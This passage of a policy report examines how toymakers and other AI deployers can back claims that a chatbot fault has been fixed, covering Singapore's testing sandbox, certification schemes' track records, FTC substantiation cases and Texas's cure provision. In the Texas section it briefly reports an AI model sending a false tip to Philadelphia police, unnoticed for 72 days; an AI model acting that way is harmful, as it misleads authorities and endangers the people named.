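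The deployers chose which risks mattered. They named inaccurate answers as a risk in 15 of the 17 cases, and harmful content and breaches of industry rules in nine each. A deployer is often the right party to make this choice. Changi General Hospital, for example, knows that a colonoscopy summary is useless if it gets the number of polyps wrong, however well it reads. But a deployer can also leave out the risk it least wants measured.

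Testers seldom used off-the-shelf benchmarks, except to check public-facing applications for harmful content. They mostly wrote or generated questions for the specific application, and many added red-teaming or simulated unusual users. Most used both people and language models as graders. Many of the deployer-tester pairs spent 50 to 100 hours on testing over two to four weeks, and most ran a few hundred test cases. If 300 independent cases produced no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate would be about 1%, which is good enough for a staff helpdesk but not for a toy bear that might give advice about knives.

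Several of the lessons apply to claims that a problem has been fixed. Thirteen of the 17 pairs had trouble finding or generating suitable test data, so a toymaker that says it "tested thoroughly" within a day of a complaint should be able to explain where its test cases came from. At Changi General Hospital, the testing firm SoftServe checked the facts that the application had extracted from a patient's records separately from the advice it based on them. If the advice is wrong, this shows which step caused the error, which testers could not learn by chatting with the application. The airport's testers also counted how many requests the concierge wrongly refused. The same count would have been useful for New York City's business chatbot, which gave fewer wrong answers partly by refusing more questions.

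Another pair tested a customer-service chatbot from the Malaysian firm Fourtitude. AI Verify Foundation's *Fourtitude.ai x AIDX* (2025) reports that the pair found the success rate of its attacks hard to interpret without a baseline. When a deployer claims to have fixed a problem, the old version of the system can serve as the baseline.

IMDA and the foundation did not ask for access to the test results, so the pilot's report describes how a bank's email generator was tested for invented facts but not how many it invented. That choice was reasonable for an exercise meant to learn about methods, because companies would have been slower to volunteer if failure meant embarrassment. But it limits what a participant can claim, because a company whose application did terribly could say "we took part in a government-backed testing programme" as truthfully as one whose application did well.

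### The Sandbox and the accredited testers

The pilot became a permanent programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, in July 2025. By May 2026 it had supported tests of 30 applications, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026). Deployers now choose a tester through ordinary commercial talks, and the pair publishes a case study. Under the terms in IMDA and AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox*, the results stay confidential between deployer and tester, and participants shouldn't expect regulators to certify anything.

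The Sandbox application closest to a talking toy is MangaChat, a chatbot that offers emotional support to children and teenagers in Singapore, mainly aged 7 to 17. The case study, *Chatbot for Children and Youths*, describes the test methods in unusual detail. The chatbot takes users through four stages, from the opening chat to the crisis responses, and the testing firm AIDX matched its tests to the stages because each could fail differently. AIDX ran 1,070 benchmark prompts, turned realistic questions into attempts to get around the safeguards, and sent messages expressing suicidal thoughts in varied wording to see whether the crisis advice stayed consistent. People reviewed all the grades assigned by a language model, since it was less reliable on emotionally subtle replies.

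The case study contains no scores, so a parent can't tell whether the chatbot handled five of the 1,070 prompts badly or 500. If it had handled them all well and the prompts were independent, the upper bound on the failure rate for prompts of that kind would be about 0.3%. The Sandbox's confidentiality rule stops the organisers from seeing MangaChat's scores but doesn't seem to stop the company from publishing them, so a parent or school considering the chatbot should ask the company for them.

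In October 2026, Singapore's AI Verify Foundation accredited its first five testing firms. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (Chee, 2026) lists them as AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. All five had taken part in the pilot, and their accreditation lasts a year. AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) reports that accreditation covers specific kinds of testing, so a firm accredited for one kind may not be qualified for another.

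A deployer that hires an accredited tester can say that a competent firm tested its product, but not that the product passed or that Singapore approved it. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*, written before the launch, warns that accreditation doesn't guarantee the safety of the systems tested and that an assessment doesn't cover later changes to them. The criteria it lists cover technical skill, track record, finances and capacity, but not who pays the tester or whether the tester may publish bad results.

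Singapore has also proposed an international standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, for benchmarking and red-teaming generative AI. Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* presents it as a way to make results reproducible and comparable. That would help with the lack of a common scale for hallucinations, which Pieces Technologies complained about, but a standard for running tests won't require anyone to publish the results.

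### The UK starts with the assessors

The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) considered certifying the professionals who check AI systems, certifying the methods they use, and accrediting the firms they work for. It chose to start with the professionals and judged the market too immature for the other two. It left the certification of AI products out of its scope.

Progress has been slow. A consortium led by BCS, the professional body for computing, began work in June 2026. By September it was still drafting a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework and a map of the information that assessors need from their clients, according to techUK's *One year on* (2026). Certification of AI auditors may follow. The government has also put £10.5 million into a Centre for AI Measurement at the National Physical Laboratory to help bring better testing tools to market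 (Horton, *NPL to lead new Centre for AI Measurement*, 2026).

Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) want the government to move faster. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, they propose that the UK's AI Security Institute help set requirements for assurance firms. UKAS could then certify firms against those requirements. They concede that this would go beyond the institute's current remit.

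A British toymaker can already hire one of the more than 500 companies in the country's AI assurance market, but the government acknowledges in its roadmap that the quality of their services is unclear. The government was probably right not to certify products before people had agreed on how to test them. Still, parents can't learn from a code of ethics for auditors whether a particular toy bear has stopped talking about matches.

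### Who applies for a badge?

A voluntary scheme can attract more careless firms than careful ones, because a careless firm may need the badge more, although the scheme's supporters tend to assume the opposite. Suppose there are 100 careful toymakers and 100 careless ones. Twenty of the careful firms apply for a badge, since the rest already have good reputations, and 50 of the careless firms apply. If the scheme approves every applicant, only 29% of the firms with a badge are careful, compared with 62% of the firms without one, so a parent would do better to buy from a firm without a badge.

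Suppose 20 careful firms and 50 careless firms apply to a scheme, and 95% of the careful firms and 10% of the careless ones pass its test. Then 19 careful firms and 5 careless ones get the scheme's badge, so 79% of badge holders are careful. Careless firms may also stop applying once they learn that they will probably fail.

TRUSTe sold privacy seals to websites whose privacy policies met its requirements. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications and Search Results* (Edelman, 2011) compared TRUSTe's list of certified sites with safety ratings for about half a million popular websites. The ratings came from SiteAdvisor, whose software visited each site, downloaded its programs to check for spyware, and signed up with new email addresses to see how much spam arrived. By this measure, 5.4% of sites with a TRUSTe seal were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of sites without one.

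The most likely explanation is that untrustworthy sites were keener to get the seal and TRUSTe did too little to keep them out, since the seal itself presumably didn't cause sites to send spam. The gap remained when Edelman looked only at more complex commercial sites, which suggests it didn't arise just because most sites with seals were commercial and had more opportunities to misbehave than personal sites. A stronger objection is that TRUSTe certified privacy policies, while SiteAdvisor measured spam and spyware, so a site could have met TRUSTe's terms and still done badly on SiteAdvisor's tests. That makes TRUSTe less to blame, but visitors who saw the word "trust" on a seal are unlikely to have drawn the distinction.

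Edelman also looked at a rival privacy seal from the Better Business Bureau, which was slower and stricter about approving sites. Sites that held the seal were slightly more trustworthy than average. A scheme can therefore avoid adverse selection.

### Responsible Care

The US chemical industry's experience is more worrying, because its scheme required more than a privacy policy. After a gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands in 1984, the industry's main trade association created Responsible Care, a set of codes on matters such as pollution and plant safety. From 1989 the association made the codes a condition of membership. In the years studied, companies largely reported on their own progress, and the association didn't expel any for failing to comply.

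King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, studied Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, by following about 3,600 plants belonging to some 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They took the toxic emissions that plants had to report to the government, weighted them by each chemical's toxicity, and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same industry. After the programme began, members improved no faster than non-members and, if anything, improved more slowly.

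Members differed from non-members in size, fame and other ways, so the result could reflect who joined rather than what the programme did. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to correct for this in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* and found a worse result. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme. A plausible reason is that membership earned plants goodwill, which reduced the pressure on them to clean up.

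But a separate 2013 paper on industrial accidents, by the same two economists, found that Responsible Care reduced the likelihood of accidents by roughly two-thirds, which makes it hard to call the programme a sham. An explosion destroys the company's own plant and attracts publicity, whereas slow pollution mostly harms the neighbours. The scheme seems to have worked where firms already had strong reasons to improve and wanted to know how. A toymaker probably has strong reasons to prevent its bear from swearing at a reviewer, but weaker ones to prevent it from giving bad advice to a child who never mentions it.

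### Schemes that seem to have worked

Cyber Essentials, which the UK government launched in 2014, is a more encouraging example. It requires organisations to have five basic technical controls, including firewalls and prompt security updates. For the basic certificate, an organisation answers a questionnaire and an assessor reviews the answers. For Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor also tests the organisation's computers. Both certificates last a year.

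The government reports that organisations with the controls make 92% fewer cyber insurance claims. Selection may explain much of that gap, because companies that get certified probably also train their staff and back up their files. Suppose careful companies make 2 claims per 100 a year and careless ones make 10, whether or not they are certified. If 90% of certified companies and 30% of uncertified ones are careful, certified companies will make about 63% fewer claims even though the certificate has no effect. Selection on that scale would explain only part of the 92% gap, but the real scale is unknown.

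St James's Place, a British wealth manager, required the more than 2,000 businesses in its network to get Cyber Essentials Plus, and reported that security incidents then fell by about 80%. This is better evidence than results from voluntary certification, because the fall can't be explained by more careful businesses choosing to take part. A fall that large is hard to dismiss, although there was no comparison group and other things may have changed in the same period.

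Management certificates can also help. In *Covenants with Weak Swords*, Potoski and Prakash (2005) studied ISO 14001, an environmental standard that resembles ISO/IEC 42001 in certifying how a firm is managed. Among more than 3,000 US plants, certified plants cut their emissions more than uncertified ones, after a statistical correction for the kind of plant that joins. Unlike Responsible Care at the time, ISO 14001 required outside audits. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is therefore modest evidence about the firm, but very little evidence about any particular fault.

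### Features of a strong scheme

No study has varied one feature of a certification scheme at a time, so the lessons here are partly guesswork. The basic level of Cyber Essentials complicates any simple list of what makes a scheme work, because it relies on a questionnaire and still seems to do some good. This is probably because engineers already know which controls stop common attacks on office computers. Nobody has an equally reliable list of controls for talking bears, so a scheme for them has to test what the bear says, for how long and on which subjects, rather than only confirm that a filter exists. The scheme's testers should choose at least some of those subjects.

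The tests should also be unannounced, so that a toymaker can't prepare a special bear for them. The scheme could buy bears from shops, much as PIRG did, and check a random fifth of its members each year. Back-checks on that scale were part of the arrangement that made Gujarat's auditors more honest.

A check deters a firm only if failing it is costly. If skipping retests saves a toymaker $10,000 a year and the chance of getting caught is 20%, the penalty has to exceed $50,000 before skipping them loses money on average. Few voluntary schemes can fine anyone that much, but losing the badge could cost more if big shops refuse to stock toys without it. Lenox and Nash (2003) compared four trade-association programmes and found that the forest-products industry's, which expelled companies, tended to attract cleaner firms, while Responsible Care attracted dirtier ones. A comparison of four programmes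 in different industries can't prove that expulsion caused this difference. TRUSTe had received more than 3,000 complaints by the time Edelman examined its records, and had not concluded that any of them required a member to change its practices.

Expelling a firm from a scheme works best when the expulsion is public. If the scheme removes the firm quietly, parents who bought its toy bear last month will still have the badge on the box and may not know it has been withdrawn. A public register should list each product, the version tested, the test date, the number of conversations and failures, and any withdrawal. Singapore's Sandbox publishes much more about method than most schemes do, and its case studies would be far more useful to buyers if they included the number of conversations and failures. Some deployers would drop out if their results were published. A compromise is to keep the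 first test's results private and publish results from the second test on, so that firms can fix what the tester found.

Renewal is the most important feature of a scheme that assesses a fix, because a product like the Kumma bear can change the day after it passes. Renewal is also easy to neglect. The US Federal Trade Commission alleged in 2014 that TRUSTe had skipped its promised annual reviews in more than 1,000 cases, and the company settled for $200,000. Even reviews carried out every year would have been too slow for Kumma, which returned to sale within weeks, apparently on a different model. AIUC-1's quarterly tests are more frequent, but a bear that changed the day after one test could still talk to children for three months before the next.

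Whenever the deployer changes the model, instructions or filters, a scheme could instead suspend the badge until the product passes the same tests again, along with some new ones. This needn't mean repeating all the original work. AIDX spent about 20 working days on MangaChat, roughly 12 of them understanding the product, designing the tests and connecting to it. Running the tests and analysing the results took the other eight, and a rerun after a small change could probably take less time than that.

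## Advertising law and the legal proof of a cure

Any firm that advertises in the United States must have evidence for its factual claims before it makes them. Lawyers call this evidence *substantiation*. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acted against Evolv over its weapons scanners, enforces the requirement under Section 5 of the FTC Act, a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices.

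The requirement goes back to a 1972 case about Un-Burn, a sunburn ointment that Pfizer had advertised as anaesthetising nerves in the skin. The FTC dismissed the complaint but warned that an advertiser without a reasonable basis for a claim breaks the law even if the claim is true, as *The Pfizer Reasonable Basis Test* explains. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2011), by 1977 the FTC considered it well established that a seller who makes a product claim is telling buyers that the claim rests on more than "mere surmise or wishful thinking".

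Alder and Birch, the two hypothetical toymakers, both announced a fix, but only Alder had evidence for its fix when it made the announcement. Birch therefore broke the law even if its untested fix worked.

### "Our chatbot is now safe for children"

Suppose Birch puts that sentence on its website on 1 June. The rule covers only objective claims, which evidence could support or refute. In its policy statement on deception, the FTC (1983) generally leaves *puffery* alone. Puffery is exaggeration that ordinary buyers don't take seriously, such as "the most lovable bear in the galaxy". Calling "safe" vague puffery would be a poor defence of Birch's sentence, because "now" implies that something was wrong and has changed, and parents may rely on that and leave a child alone with the bear. It would be a reasonable defence of "we care about safety", which asserts hardly anything.

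Birch is also responsible for what reasonable parents take the sentence to mean, whatever Birch intended. Ferguson (2024), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, argued that a company that uses an ambiguous word without defining it must have evidence for every reasonable interpretation. Ferguson, who later became the FTC's chairman, was writing about the word "bias", but "safe" is at least as ambiguous. Parents might take it to mean that the bear won't talk about sex, tell a child where to find knives, encourage secrets or leak recordings. "Children" might mean three-year-olds or twelve-year-olds. Birch can either collect evidence for all of these meanings or write a narrower sentence.

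Under the same principle, claims about process protect a firm less than they seem to. "We have completed a thorough safety audit" can be literally true even if the bear still fails in 8% of conversations. If reasonable parents would conclude from that statement that the bear is fixed, the firm also needs evidence that it is.

The evidence must exist before the claim appears. If Birch's bear passes a test on 10 June, the result doesn't undo the violation on 1 June. Under its policy statement on substantiation, the FTC (1984) may consider later evidence when it decides whether to sue, how good the earlier evidence was, and how broad an order should be. It also concedes that suing over a claim that turned out to be true is often a poor use of its resources. So the FTC probably wouldn't sue Birch if the bear passed, but Birch would be relying on luck and the FTC's discretion.

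A firm that cites evidence in an advertisement must have that evidence. If Birch writes "tests show that our chatbot is safe", the FTC expects it to have those tests, and if it writes "independent tests show", somebody independent must have done them. An advertisement can also imply more than it states. "Tested by child psychologists" would lead many parents to expect that the psychologists had studied how children react to the bear. The phrase would mislead those parents if two psychologists had only spent an afternoon typing questions into a laptop.

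### How much evidence is reasonable

When an advertisement doesn't mention any particular evidence, the FTC decides how much the firm needed by weighing six considerations, known as the *Pfizer factors*. It assigns them no weights and gives no minimum number of tests. Applied to Birch's sentence, they look roughly like this:

| Factor | Birch's claim |
|---|---|
| Type of claim | A safety claim that a parent can't check in an evening |
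| Product | A talking toy for young children |
| Consequences if the claim is false | A child might follow directions to the knives |
| Benefits if the claim is true | Parents can pick out a safer toy |
| Cost of getting evidence | Low for test conversations, high for a study of real children |
| What experts consider reasonable | Unsettled, though Singapore's guidelines suggest minimum test sizes |

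The type of claim, the product and the consequences of a false claim all favour demanding more evidence. The benefits of a true claim favour demanding less, because a standard that nobody could meet would also silence firms with safe toys. Birch could cite cost as a reason not to run a two-year study of child development, but not as a reason to skip running 300 conversations overnight.

*FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, notes that the standards for evidence about AI performance are still developing, which makes expert opinion the awkward factor. This gives a firm some room to argue that its modest test was reasonable, but it doesn't help a firm that ran no test.

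For health and safety claims, advertisers usually need "competent and reliable scientific evidence", according to FindLaw's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a guide for small businesses. Kelley Drye's *Advertising and Marketing Standards* adds that test results should be statistically significant at the 95% level. This standard is less strict than it sounds, because neither it nor the Pfizer factors specify which failure rate counts as "safe". By the rule of three, 50 conversations without a failure meet the standard for a claimed failure rate below 6%, and 3,000 meet it for one below 0.1%. A toymaker could legally print "fails in fewer than 6% of conversations" on a talking bear's box, but presumably few parents would accept that rate and buy the bear.

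### Workado's borrowed 98%

The FTC's case against Workado is the closest to a small deployer's situation, because the company advertised an accuracy figure for a model it hadn't trained. Workado, based in Arizona, sold an "AI Content Detector" that classified text as written by a person or a chatbot. From 2022 to 2024 its website advertised accuracy figures as high as 98.3%, and for about a year the company offered unlimited use for $49 a month.

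The FTC's *Complaint* traces the number to students in Norway, who built the underlying model for an undergraduate thesis and put it online for anyone to use. They had trained it to tell human-written research abstracts from abstracts written by ChatGPT. Without running any tests of its own, Workado took the students' published result for academic text and advertised it for blog posts and marketing copy, including text from chatbots that the students hadn't used in training.

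The students had also published results for non-academic text. Their best overall accuracy on a mixture of human and AI writing was 74.5%, and the model recognised only 53.2% of the AI-written texts. An FTC press release attributed the 53.2% figure to "independent testing", but Mufarrige (2026), the head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, called it "internal testing" in *Prepared Remarks for Venable Advertising Law Symposium*. The complaint is the better source, and it attributes the figure to the students. The FTC doesn't appear to have tested the detector itself.

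The complaint's comparison with a coin toss also needs a qualification. If the 53.2% and 74.5% figures came from the same test, and half of its texts were AI-written, the model must have correctly classified about 96% of the human-written ones, since the average of 53.2% and 95.8% is 74.5%. It would then have missed nearly half the AI writing but rarely flagged human writing as AI, which a coin toss would do half the time. Still, 74.5% is far below 98%, and Workado could have discovered this by testing its product on 200 blog posts.

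A toymaker that advertises its supplier's child-safety score as a result for the bear makes the same mistake.

Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations. Under the FTC's *Decision and Order*, which became final in August 2025, it can't make claims about how well its detectors work without "competent and reliable evidence". The order defines this as tests, studies or other expert evidence that qualified people have produced objectively, using methods their profession accepts as accurate. These people don't have to be outsiders, so a company's own engineers could qualify. The evidence must also be sufficient in "quality, quantity, and timeliness" when Workado first makes a claim and each time it repeats it. Requiring current evidence for each repetition may be the most useful part of the order for a product whose model can change overnight.

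Workado must also keep records of how it tested, how it kept training data out of the tests, why the test data suited the product's expected uses, and any complaints or results that contradict the claim. An honest test report for a toy would need most of the same information.

The order does not require Workado to make its evidence public. The privacy group EPIC (2025) asked the FTC to require independent testing, and the Center for AI and Digital Policy also wanted Workado to publish its detectors' efficacy on its website. The FTC declined both requests, saying that the order already required Workado to hold and keep sufficient evidence. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) had described a duty to post a statement about the evidence online within a day of making a claim. The final order contains no such duty, but one of its definitions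 still refers by name to a provision on a "Public Statement", so the provision was evidently drafted and later removed.

Workado's subscribers got an email explaining that the FTC had found no proof for the company's claim of 98% accuracy. If Workado advertises 90% accuracy next year, the order will not give those subscribers a right to see the evidence.

### IntelliVision and "zero gender or racial bias"

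IntelliVision sells facial recognition software, which other companies build into products such as home security systems. The law firm Faegre Drinker's *FTC Sends a Reminder to Facial Recognition Tech Companies* (2025) sets out the company's claims and the FTC's objections. IntelliVision advertised that its software had "one of the highest accuracy rates on the market" and "zero gender or racial bias", and that it had been trained on millions of faces. It also claimed that nobody could fool the software with a photograph.

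The company had some evidence, but less than it advertised. It had submitted its algorithm to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency that tests facial recognition, and the algorithm wasn't among the hundred best. The algorithm's error rates differed between sexes and racial groups. The company's "millions of faces" were images of about 100,000 people plus altered copies of those images. The company also lacked enough evidence for the claim about photographs.

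The FTC announced its case against IntelliVision in December 2024 and made the settlement final the next month. The FTC's *Decision and Order* for IntelliVision requires testing before any claim about accuracy or bias, whereas its order of the same title for Workado allows "other evidence" besides tests. IntelliVision must record the dates, methods and results of its tests, the number and source of the images, the number of different people in them, and anything that contradicts the results. The number of people matters because an altered photograph of a face, like a repeat of the same scripted conversation, adds little new information.

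IntelliVision was reckless to claim "zero", since no finite test can support that claim and its own result wasn't even perfect. A toymaker that promises its bear will "never" discuss dangerous objects takes on the same burden of proof.

In both cases somebody else had already published numbers that contradicted the advertisement. There is no public ranking of talking bears, but the FTC doesn't need one to act against an unsupported claim. It can ask the firm for its evidence and bring a case if there isn't any. It might take only one letter to prove that Birch had no test results on 1 June, while proving that a bear is unsafe might take thousands of conversations.

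### Enforcement up to late 2026

The FTC has brought such cases under both the Biden and Trump administrations. DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026) describes the action against Cox Media Group and two smaller marketing firms, announced in May, as the thirteenth "AI-washing" case since 2024. The firms had sold small businesses an AI tool that supposedly listened to conversations through smart devices. According to the FTC, the tool didn't exist and the firms were reselling email lists. In August the FTC (2026) finalised orders requiring the firms to pay a total of $930,000.

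The count depends on what one includes. *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later* (Fleischaker, 2026) reports more than a dozen in 2025 alone, which is hard to reconcile with DLA Piper's count of thirteen in over two years. DLA Piper's figure looks more dependable because it comes from an explicit running count, but even the higher figure is small for a country where so many firms advertise AI.

A toymaker would be an unusual target, since seven of the last eight cases in DLA Piper's count involved claims made to other businesses. The FTC did act in 2025 against Apitor, which makes connected robot toys, but that case concerned the collection of children's data, not what the toys said.

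In December 2025 the FTC cancelled an earlier order against Rytr, a writing tool that customers could use to produce fake reviews. Mufarrige defended the decision by saying that a technology isn't illegal merely because someone might misuse it. A model supplier is therefore unlikely to be held liable for a toymaker's false claim just because its model is in the toy. It is more likely to be held liable if it wrote the misleading brochure that the toymaker gave to parents, since the FTC charged Cox's two partners over similar marketing materials.

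In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement on the "suppression of accuracy" in AI systems. Under the proposal, as Inside Privacy (2026) explains, a company may be deceiving users if it steers a system's answers towards undisclosed objectives that users wouldn't expect, even to comply with a state law. The company can reduce its risk by disclosing the steering prominently. Errors caused by the technology's limits, such as hallucinations, generally don't raise the same concern. The proposal has little to do with accuracy figures like Workado's.

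Parents already expect a toy bear not to tell a three-year-old where the knives are, so instructing it not to seems unlikely to deceive anyone. A history tutor that quietly avoids the subject of slavery because parents complained would better illustrate what worries the FTC. Either firm could disclose the restriction in a sentence on the box. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, oppose the proposal on other grounds. They object that the government shouldn't make itself the judge of truth, and want the FTC to concentrate on protecting consumers.

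The FTC is also examining the largest suppliers. Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reported an industry-wide inquiry into AI's dangers to consumers. Two weeks later, Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that the FTC had demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic over recent safety incidents. The FTC may eventually use these documents to test some of the supplier safety claims that small deployers repeat.

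Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida had done so in June (Tech Policy Press, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't. OpenAI says its protections for young users are industry-leading. If the cases reach judgment, they could help settle how specific a safety statement must be before a court treats it as a factual claim instead of puffery.

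### Britain, the EU and Canada

The British advertising industry's CAP Code similarly requires advertisers to hold documentary evidence for objective claims before publishing them. The Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), which applies the code, can't fine anyone, but it can tell a firm to withdraw an advertisement. It also publishes rulings that name the firm and explain any shortcomings in its evidence. A separate regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority, can fine firms up to 10% of their worldwide turnover for misleading consumers.

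Under Article 12 of the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, courts or regulators can require a trader to prove a factual claim, and can treat the claim as inaccurate if the proof is missing or insufficient. The article doesn't expressly require the evidence to predate the advertisement, so Birch might have a better chance of defending its claim with a test on 10 June than it would in the United States, though the test might not support the claim.

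Canada's rule best fits a claim that a problem has been fixed. Under the Competition Act, a firm may not make a claim to the public about a product's performance or efficacy unless it has based the claim on an "adequate and proper test", and the firm must prove that it did. The claim that a system "no longer tells children where to find knives" surely describes performance, though it is debatable whether "safe for children" does.

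In 2013 an Ontario court applied the rule to a claim that it found wasn't false or misleading. Chatr, a mobile phone brand owned by Rogers, had advertised fewer dropped calls than its new competitors. The court found that the company hadn't tested the claim adequately in some cities before advertising there, and later imposed a penalty of C$500,000. The case may also be relevant to a toymaker that tests its bear only in English and advertises the result in French.

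### Sixty days to cure in Texas

Texas has a law that deals with fixes themselves. Its AI statute took effect on 1 January 2026, and section 552.104 of the state's Business and Commerce Code gives a firm accused of breaking it a chance to put things right. The procedure in the Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025) works like this:

1. The attorney general tells the firm in writing which provisions it has allegedly violated.
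2. The attorney general can't sue for 60 days.
3. If the firm cures the violation within that time and submits a written statement, the attorney general can't sue over it at all.

The statement has to affirm that the firm has cured the violation, provided supporting documentation and made any changes to its internal policies needed to reasonably prevent another violation. The firm doesn't have to submit a statement and can instead contest the accusation and risk a lawsuit.

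The law requires a firm's documents to show "the manner in which the person cured the violation", which is mainly evidence that the firm made a change. This is more than most customers get from a firm that claims a fix, but it leaves out much of what makes such a claim believable. The law doesn't define a cure or require the firm to reproduce the fault, retest the product, state a failure rate or check for new faults.

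The attorney general could reply that a fix that doesn't work isn't a cure, even if it is well documented. That seems the better reading, and it would let the state sue if the violation continued. But someone would first have to discover that it had continued, and 60 days is a short time to do that. Anthropic took 72 days to notice that its model had sent a false tip to Philadelphia's police.

Paperwork is enough to prove that some violations have been cured. For example, the law requires healthcare providers to tell patients when they use AI in treatment. A clinic that forgot can add a notice to its forms and send the attorney general a copy as proof.

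Most chatbot faults don't break this Texas law, because many of its prohibitions depend on intent. A firm may not deploy an AI system "in a manner that intentionally aims to" encourage self-harm, violence or crime. Other provisions forbid intentional discrimination and systems whose sole purpose is to violate constitutional rights or make certain sexual images. Another forbids intentionally distributing a system that describes sexual conduct in text conversations while impersonating a child. FoloToy's bear, Kumma, discussed sex with testers and told them where to find knives, but nobody has suggested that FoloToy intended this, and the bear didn't impersonate a child. On those facts, FoloToy would have had little to cure under this law. The same would be true of a firm whose chatbot encouraged self-harm by accident.

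The penalties can also favor a firm that falsely reports a cure over one that ignores the notice. A court can impose $10,000 to $12,000 for a curable violation that the firm didn't cure, and the same amount for breach of a cure statement. If a firm that falsely reports a cure has a 20% chance of getting caught and would then pay the maximum for both, its expected penalty is $4,800 (20% of $24,000). That is less than half the minimum for a firm that ignores the notice and loses in court. Daily penalties of $2,000 to $40,000 for a continued violation could raise both figures substantially, and other laws against deceiving officials may apply. Even so, the attorney general has good reason to check a cure statement before accepting it.

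The law gives firms a better reason to test before anyone complains. A firm can't be liable for a violation that it discovers through its own testing, including red-teaming, or through feedback from others. Read literally, this rule protects even a firm that finds a violation and does nothing about it, which the legislature is very unlikely to have wanted. But the rule removes a common excuse for not testing, the fear that the results will become evidence against the firm.

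Texas's legislature next meets in regular session in January 2027, so the wording probably won't change before then. How often firms use the cure provision is harder to tell, because it doesn't require the attorney general to publish the notices or the statements. A firm could receive a notice, report a cure and avoid a lawsuit without its customers finding out. The state's case against Pieces Technologies, over hallucination rates, came before the AI law and relied on ordinary consumer protection law. That older law doesn't depend on what a company intended its software to do, and it is still more useful against an exaggerated safety claim.

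### Evidence that stays in the file

Advertising law sets a sensible standard but enforces it weakly. No regulator reviews most firms' claims before they are published, and the FTC usually acts after customers have relied on them. Workado paid nothing over its 98% claim, though Crowell & Moring notes that each later violation of the order could cost it up to $53,088. Getting compensation for customers is also slow when a company won't settle. According to DLA Piper, in a case like Cox's the FTC would first have to win an administrative order and then bring a second case in federal court.

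If an untested safety claim earns a toymaker $20,000 and an FTC case would cost it $100,000, the expected cost of a case exceeds the profit only if the chance of a case is above 20%. The FTC brought thirteen cases in more than two years, hardly any about toys, so the chance is probably far lower. This calculation leaves out firms that follow the rule because it is the law. It also leaves out larger companies, whose lawyers won't approve an advertisement without seeing the evidence, though a firm of five may have no lawyer.

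The process also keeps good evidence from the public. The FTC asks for substantiation through nonpublic requests and expects to reveal such investigations only rarely before they end. If Birch's file is empty, the public may learn about it from a complaint, but if Alder's is excellent, the FTC has no case to announce and parents never see the tests that would have reassured them. The National Advertising Division, the US advertising industry's own review body, creates a public record of its decisions, but as Fleischaker points out, they don't have the force of law.

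Parents can't always compel a company to produce its evidence. California's courts, for example, have held that a private plaintiff has to prove an advertisement false, and that only public authorities can demand the advertiser's substantiation. A parent with one bear would therefore have to rely on test conversations again. The parent can still write to the company and ask what evidence it had when it made the claim. The company may refuse to answer, but if it followed the law, it already has that evidence on file.

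## How much evidence to ask of a small firm

A toymaker with five employees can obey advertising law and still not know how much evidence it should keep on file. The FTC's Pfizer factors include the cost of getting evidence, but not the size of the firm paying for it. Small firms can argue that they should have to prove less than large ones.

### The case for lighter demands

The argument has four steps:

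1. Testing has fixed costs, which are the same for a thousand bears as for a million.
2. A small firm has few sales to spread them over.
3. Heavy demands therefore push small firms out and protect the large ones already in the market.
4. So the standard of proof should fall with the size of the firm.

The first two steps are often right. A 2021 study for the European Commission estimated that a provider of high-risk AI with no quality management system would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up, plus about €71,000 a year to maintain it. For a firm that sells 2,000 bears, the set-up alone would cost €97 to €165 per bear, while Kumma itself sold for $99. For a firm that sells a million, it would cost €0.19 to €0.33 per bear.

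The third step is less certain. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the American Innovators Network objected that SB 1119, a California bill on chatbots and children, would impose disproportionate costs on start-ups. OpenAI supported the bill, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026). A large company might well support a rule that hurts its smaller rivals, but it might also support a rule because it is reasonable. And large companies don't always welcome heavy rules. For example, xAI sued in April 2026 to block Colorado's first AI law, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2026).

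The fourth step doesn't follow from the other three. If fixed costs are the problem, firms could share them, a government could subsidise them, or somebody could find a cheaper test. Lowering the standard instead shifts the burden to customers.

### A child is no safer because the toymaker is small

The opposing view is that firms should have to provide stronger proof when the possible harm is more severe or could reach more people. Suppose two firms sell talking bears that fail in 1 conversation in 1,000, and every child has two conversations a day. A firm with 500 customers will have about one failure a day, and a firm with 500,000 will have about 1,000. A regulator with one inspector should send her to the larger firm. But each child faces the same risk, one failure every 500 days on average, so a parent has no reason to accept weaker proof from the smaller firm.

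Defenders of small firms can reply that strict demands mostly constrain the firms that obey them. If Alder gives up, parents may buy from a seller that nobody can trace, like the maker of the plush toy that the BBC tested. This is a serious worry and a reason to enforce whatever standard exists against anonymous sellers too.

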